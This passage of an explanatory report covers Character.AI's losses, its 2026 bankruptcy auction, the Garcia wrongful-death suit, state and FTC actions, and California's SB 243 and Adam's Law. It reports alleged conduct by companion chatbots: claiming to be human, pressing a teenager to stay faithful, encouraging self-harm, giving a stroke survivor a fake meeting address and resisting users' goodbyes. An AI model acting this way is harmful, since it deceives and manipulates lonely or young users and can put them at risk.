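| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

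The company only began showing ads in the app in mid-2025, so in 2024 it depended mainly on subscriptions. Even in their best month, these covered about a fifth of that year's average bill for compute, the rented computing power that runs the models. The company was losing a great deal of money well before it banned anyone, and Adams wrote that it had struggled with profitability "at all times".

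The ban probably did not make the 2026 losses much worse. If minors had brought in a tenth of revenue in the company's best month, losing all of it would have cost about $530,000 a month, or about 6% of the reported loss. For the ban to explain even half the loss, minors would have had to bring in around 80% of that month's revenue. The ban must also have saved some of the money spent on computing for minors' chats. For teenagers who used the free version heavily, those savings may have been larger than the lost advertising revenue.

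The figures allow for other causes. Compute and pay came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026, only $4.2 million more than the record monthly revenue. The remaining $4 million to $5 million of the monthly loss must come from weaker revenue, other costs such as legal fees, or both, but the reported figures don't show the split.

Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In one court document, it lists high costs first, then potential liabilities from litigation, which includes suits by families of teenagers who died or harmed themselves. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. This admission is fairly strong evidence because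 a company seeking a buyer has some interest in presenting its troubles as fixable.

Koebler also argues that many AI companies have similar costs and that the larger ones survive by raising new money or drawing on advertising profits. The ban could have mattered more than the revenue figures imply, most plausibly by discouraging investors. They might have seen an app that was losing its youngest users and facing lawsuits over them, and decided not to fund another year of losses. There is no direct evidence that any investor reasoned this way, but according to the company, many employees left because they doubted its long-term viability.

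Character.AI tried to cut its costs before it filed. It moved reply generation to cheaper chips, reduced its staff and fine-tuned freely available foundation models, the large general models underneath a chatbot, instead of continuing to develop its own. 404 Media called changes to the product "enshittification", slang for making a service worse to get more money out of it. Adult users kept their characters' names and descriptions, but the models producing the replies changed. De Freitas's experiments give reason to worry about this sort of update, though nobody has published a comparable study of how Character.AI's users reacted.

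Demand for companion apps in general was growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts their mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the first quarter of 2023, when Luka removed erotic roleplay. Three months as good as Character.AI's best would bring in about $16 million. The company had failed to earn enough from its enormous volume of free conversation to pay for it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether customers would pay for a companion with less memory or warmth.

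### The December auction

Disney opened the bidding in the bankruptcy sale with an offer of $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A year earlier, it had sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters. The licence is perpetual but non-exclusive, so Disney can use the technology without owning the app, and the app's next owner can use it too.

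Bidders competed mainly for the app itself. Before the auction, the eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs, had offered $10 million. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Smirks and Pangs had been formed a day before making the offer and that the deal put no privacy limits on the bidder. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. The auction ended on 2 December with a winning bid of $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The bid and Disney's licence together equal about a twentieth of the company's $1 billion valuation by investors in 2023.

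Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner with the app. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer and says the transfer lets people continue "without interruption". The announced terms exclude under-18s' accounts and all associated data.

The transfer gives the buyer a commercial reason to preserve continuity. Without the chat histories, it would own a well-known app whose users had to start again with characters that had no record of them. But the winning bid also pays for the brand, the website and the models, so it doesn't show how much the chat histories alone are worth. The terms can't guarantee that a character will seem the same if the new owner changes the model again.

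As of 6 December, the court had approved neither deal. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, has the right to buy the platform. Character.AI had said in October that it would wind the app down if nobody made an offer that allowed it to keep running.

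## Lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and California's SB 243

US courts and regulators have treated companion apps mainly as a child safety issue. They have paid more attention to age checks, warnings and conversations about suicide than to memory, personality or empathy. Two important exceptions are a May 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Florida, which let a mother sue Character.AI over the human-like design of its characters, and a California law that will restrict several of these features for under-18s from July 2027.

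### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and upgraded to the paid version. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one character and could not go a day without it. In one exchange Garcia quoted, the character asked him to stay faithful to it.

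Much of Megan Garcia's case concerned how human the characters seemed. She alleged that they stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", showed the three dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real people. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she also blamed constant validation, possessiveness and a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". She asked Congress for a ban on "romantic or sensual" replies to children, along with age checks, safety testing, crisis protocols and parental access to children's data. She did not ask it to restrict memory or human-like design in general.

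The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of her claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. They also said that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that required them to prevent his suicide. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and computing supplier. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

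In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She left the founders' challenge to the court's jurisdiction open while Garcia gathered evidence on it. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

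### Is a personality a product?

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. American courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

In one of the decisions Conway drew on, a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product after a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. Conway's examples of design choices in Character.AI were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. These mannerisms are part of a companion's personality, but her examples did not include memory. She also treated the model's human-like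 nature as the alleged defect in the claim against Google.

Her distinction is much harder to apply to a companion than to Lyft. A ride-hailing app can distract a driver whatever its messages say, but a companion's personality consists almost entirely of words. "I love you" is an expression, but training a model to say it to lonely users is also a design choice. Garcia could pursue the stuttering and the typing dots as defects, but it is less clear whether she could have pursued the affection as one.

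Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared its characters to those in video games, which have First Amendment protection, but she wanted them to explain why a language model's words communicate ideas in the sense that matters for the First Amendment. She cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove from a website. Conway did accept that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. If a higher court decides that chatbot replies are speech, it will be much harder to win damages for harm caused by a companion's warmth, or for a state to restrict that warmth.

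The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called the First Amendment analysis in Conway's ruling "cursory". The legal commentator Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how these cases will end.

The case never reached a jury. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it along with other families' suits, and the court dismissed it in October. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts five settlements and describes them all as wrongful-death cases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), says the claims against Character.AI include that it contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged teenagers to be violent towards their own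 families. The settlements did not decide liability, and Conway's order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts can find persuasive but don't have to follow.

### The states' cases

Kentucky has made the broadest claim about design. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), filed on 8 January, the state's Attorney General alleges that the company's human-like chatbots are "defective by design". The complaint relies partly on the history of LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the company's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked on. In 2022 a Google engineer publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. The Attorney General argues that the founders therefore knew they were releasing a product that "could emulate consciousness" and influence vulnerable people.

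This is close to Suleyman's worry about seemingly conscious AI, but the Attorney General is concerned about manipulation of users rather than a future campaign for AI rights. The complaint mentions "expanded memory" as a benefit of a paid subscription, to show that the company made money from people in Kentucky. In October 2026 the Attorney General released passages that had been left out of the public version. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that these passages allege that in 2025 chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to harm themselves. Oberoi tested the app after the company had added safeguards and could not reproduce the behaviour.

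Pennsylvania's case is narrower. Its medical board alleged in May 2026 that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor. Character.AI could fix that by changing what characters claim about their qualifications, without changing the rest of their personalities.

Many other states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued. They failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy, and on 14 October 2026 they gave the bankruptcy court a list of conditions for any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny, they wanted:

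- age checks that don't rely only on the birthdate a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chat
- crisis safeguards
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale
- a bar on training models with chats beyond what users had agreed to

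The states were reserving their right to object to a sale, so these conditions were demands rather than orders. The last two concern stored conversations, which a companion's memory depends on. But a buyer could meet every condition and still sell adults a warm character that remembers them.

### The FTC inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders require companies to provide information for a study and do not necessarily lead to enforcement. Luka, which makes Replika, and Glimpse AI, which makes Nomi, did not receive orders.

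The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. It also asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits and inform users and parents about risks. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak noted that the companies' chatbots can remember earlier conversations, and said the agency wanted to know, for each age group, how long people use them and which characters are most popular.

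The answers could be very useful, because companies know how much longer users stay with one character than another and how much users pay, but rarely publish it. But only Character Technologies, of the seven, depended mainly on selling conversations with characters, and the study concentrates on children and teenagers. Senators Scott and Gillibrand asked the agency to look at older adults too in their *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (2026). The letter describes a man who had trouble concentrating after a stroke. His AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

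FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the report could give lawmakers evidence to replace anecdotes and would inform the agency's approach to enforcement. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published it.

In January 2025, advocacy groups including Encode and the Young People's Alliance filed a separate FTC complaint alleging that Luka marketed its Replika app deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint challenges the companion's warmth more directly than anything in the 6(b) study. But such complaints do not oblige the FTC to act, and the agency has announced no action on this one.

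### What SB 243 requires

California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition also mentions "anthropomorphic features" and the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. These traits roughly correspond to empathy, personality and memory, although the statute never uses those words for them.

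SB 243 uses these features to determine which products it covers but does not limit them, so a company can give its companion a better memory or a more affectionate manner without violating it. The definition may also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, because it depends on what a system can do rather than what people mainly use it for. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers that don't form a continuing relationship.

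A company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. This leaves a lot of room for characters that claim to be human as part of a story. In November 2026, Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI whether it was human. It replied, "I am quite human, I assure you; I feel pain". Few reasonable people would think they were talking to Oscar Wilde, so the company might not have to disclose that the character is artificial, even though Suleyman wants to ban this sort of claim. The test may also fail to protect people who are more easily misled.

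If a company knows a user is a minor, it must always tell them that the companion is AI. During continuing interactions, it must repeat this at least every three hours and remind them to take a break. A Character.AI user who spends the average two hours a day on the service would never see the reminder, even in one sitting. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but the law does not mention romantic text.

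The crisis rules protect adults as well. A company may offer a companion only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. The company must publish the details of its protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it made and what its protocols are.

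SB 243 includes a private right of action, so injured users can sue without waiting for a government agency to act. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The statute does not define what counts as one violation. If a company failed to warn 10,000 minors and each proved an injury, it would owe at least $10 million at one violation per minor, nearly twice Character.AI's revenue in its best month.

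An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the product more. This rule might have covered the replies De Freitas's team found when users tried to say goodbye. The legislature dropped it before passing the bill, so the final law regulates warnings to users much more than efforts to keep them using the product.

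### Whether reminders work

Reminding users that a companion is AI can correct a false belief, but people in De Freitas's loneliness experiments found comfort in companions they knew were software. Reminders may matter more for younger users. Garcia alleged that Sewell lacked the maturity to understand that the character was not real.

The loss of goodwill found in *CompanionSim* gives companies a commercial reason to keep reminders rare, but it does not show that reminders make attached users less attached. Reminders could also harm someone who is isolated and upset by telling them, in the middle of a conversation, that nobody is there. Nobody seems to have tested SB 243's three-hour reminder on regular users, so it could help them, harm them or have too small an effect to notice.

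### Adam's Law

California has since passed a law that regulates the features themselves, though only for under-18s. The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its rules start in July 2027. The table compares its rules with those of SB 243, using the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law (under-18s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | No limit | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 |
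| Claims to be human or have feelings | Disclosure if a reasonable person would be misled | Company must try to prevent claims of being human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Romance | No limit on romantic text | Company must try to prevent expressed or simulated romantic interest |
| Emotional support and praise | No limit | Company must try to prevent excessive flattery and encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally |
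| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Damages in private suits | At least $1,000 per violation | Actual damages only |

The ban on claiming consciousness or emotion closely resembles the rule Suleyman proposed. The law also restricts some ways of keeping people in the app. A companion must not discourage a child from taking breaks, or present a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. These rules require makers to take "reasonable measures", so one forbidden sentence from a chatbot would not automatically put its maker in breach.

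Adam's Law is weaker in other respects. Children can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors, however, can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need independent safety audits before 2032. At the rate of its best month, Character.AI would take in about $64 million a year, far below that threshold.

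The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors without giving the repeal a later start date, so the repeal should take effect in January 2027, six months before the new protections begin. During those six months, neither law appears to require a company to remind a teenager to take a break.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media regulation. Ambrose also warns that the nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could subject companies to conflicting rules. The report favours transparency, parental controls and narrower safeguards against documented harms. The risk of conflicting rules is a good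 argument for a single federal standard, but it doesn't settle whether that standard should allow a chatbot to profess love to a 13-year-old.

Adam's Law could also affect adults. A company must either determine users' ages, normally from information supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. For Replika, the second option would mean trying to stop its chatbot from simulating romance with adults who pay for a "Romantic Partner". Luka therefore has a strong commercial reason to find out how old its users are.
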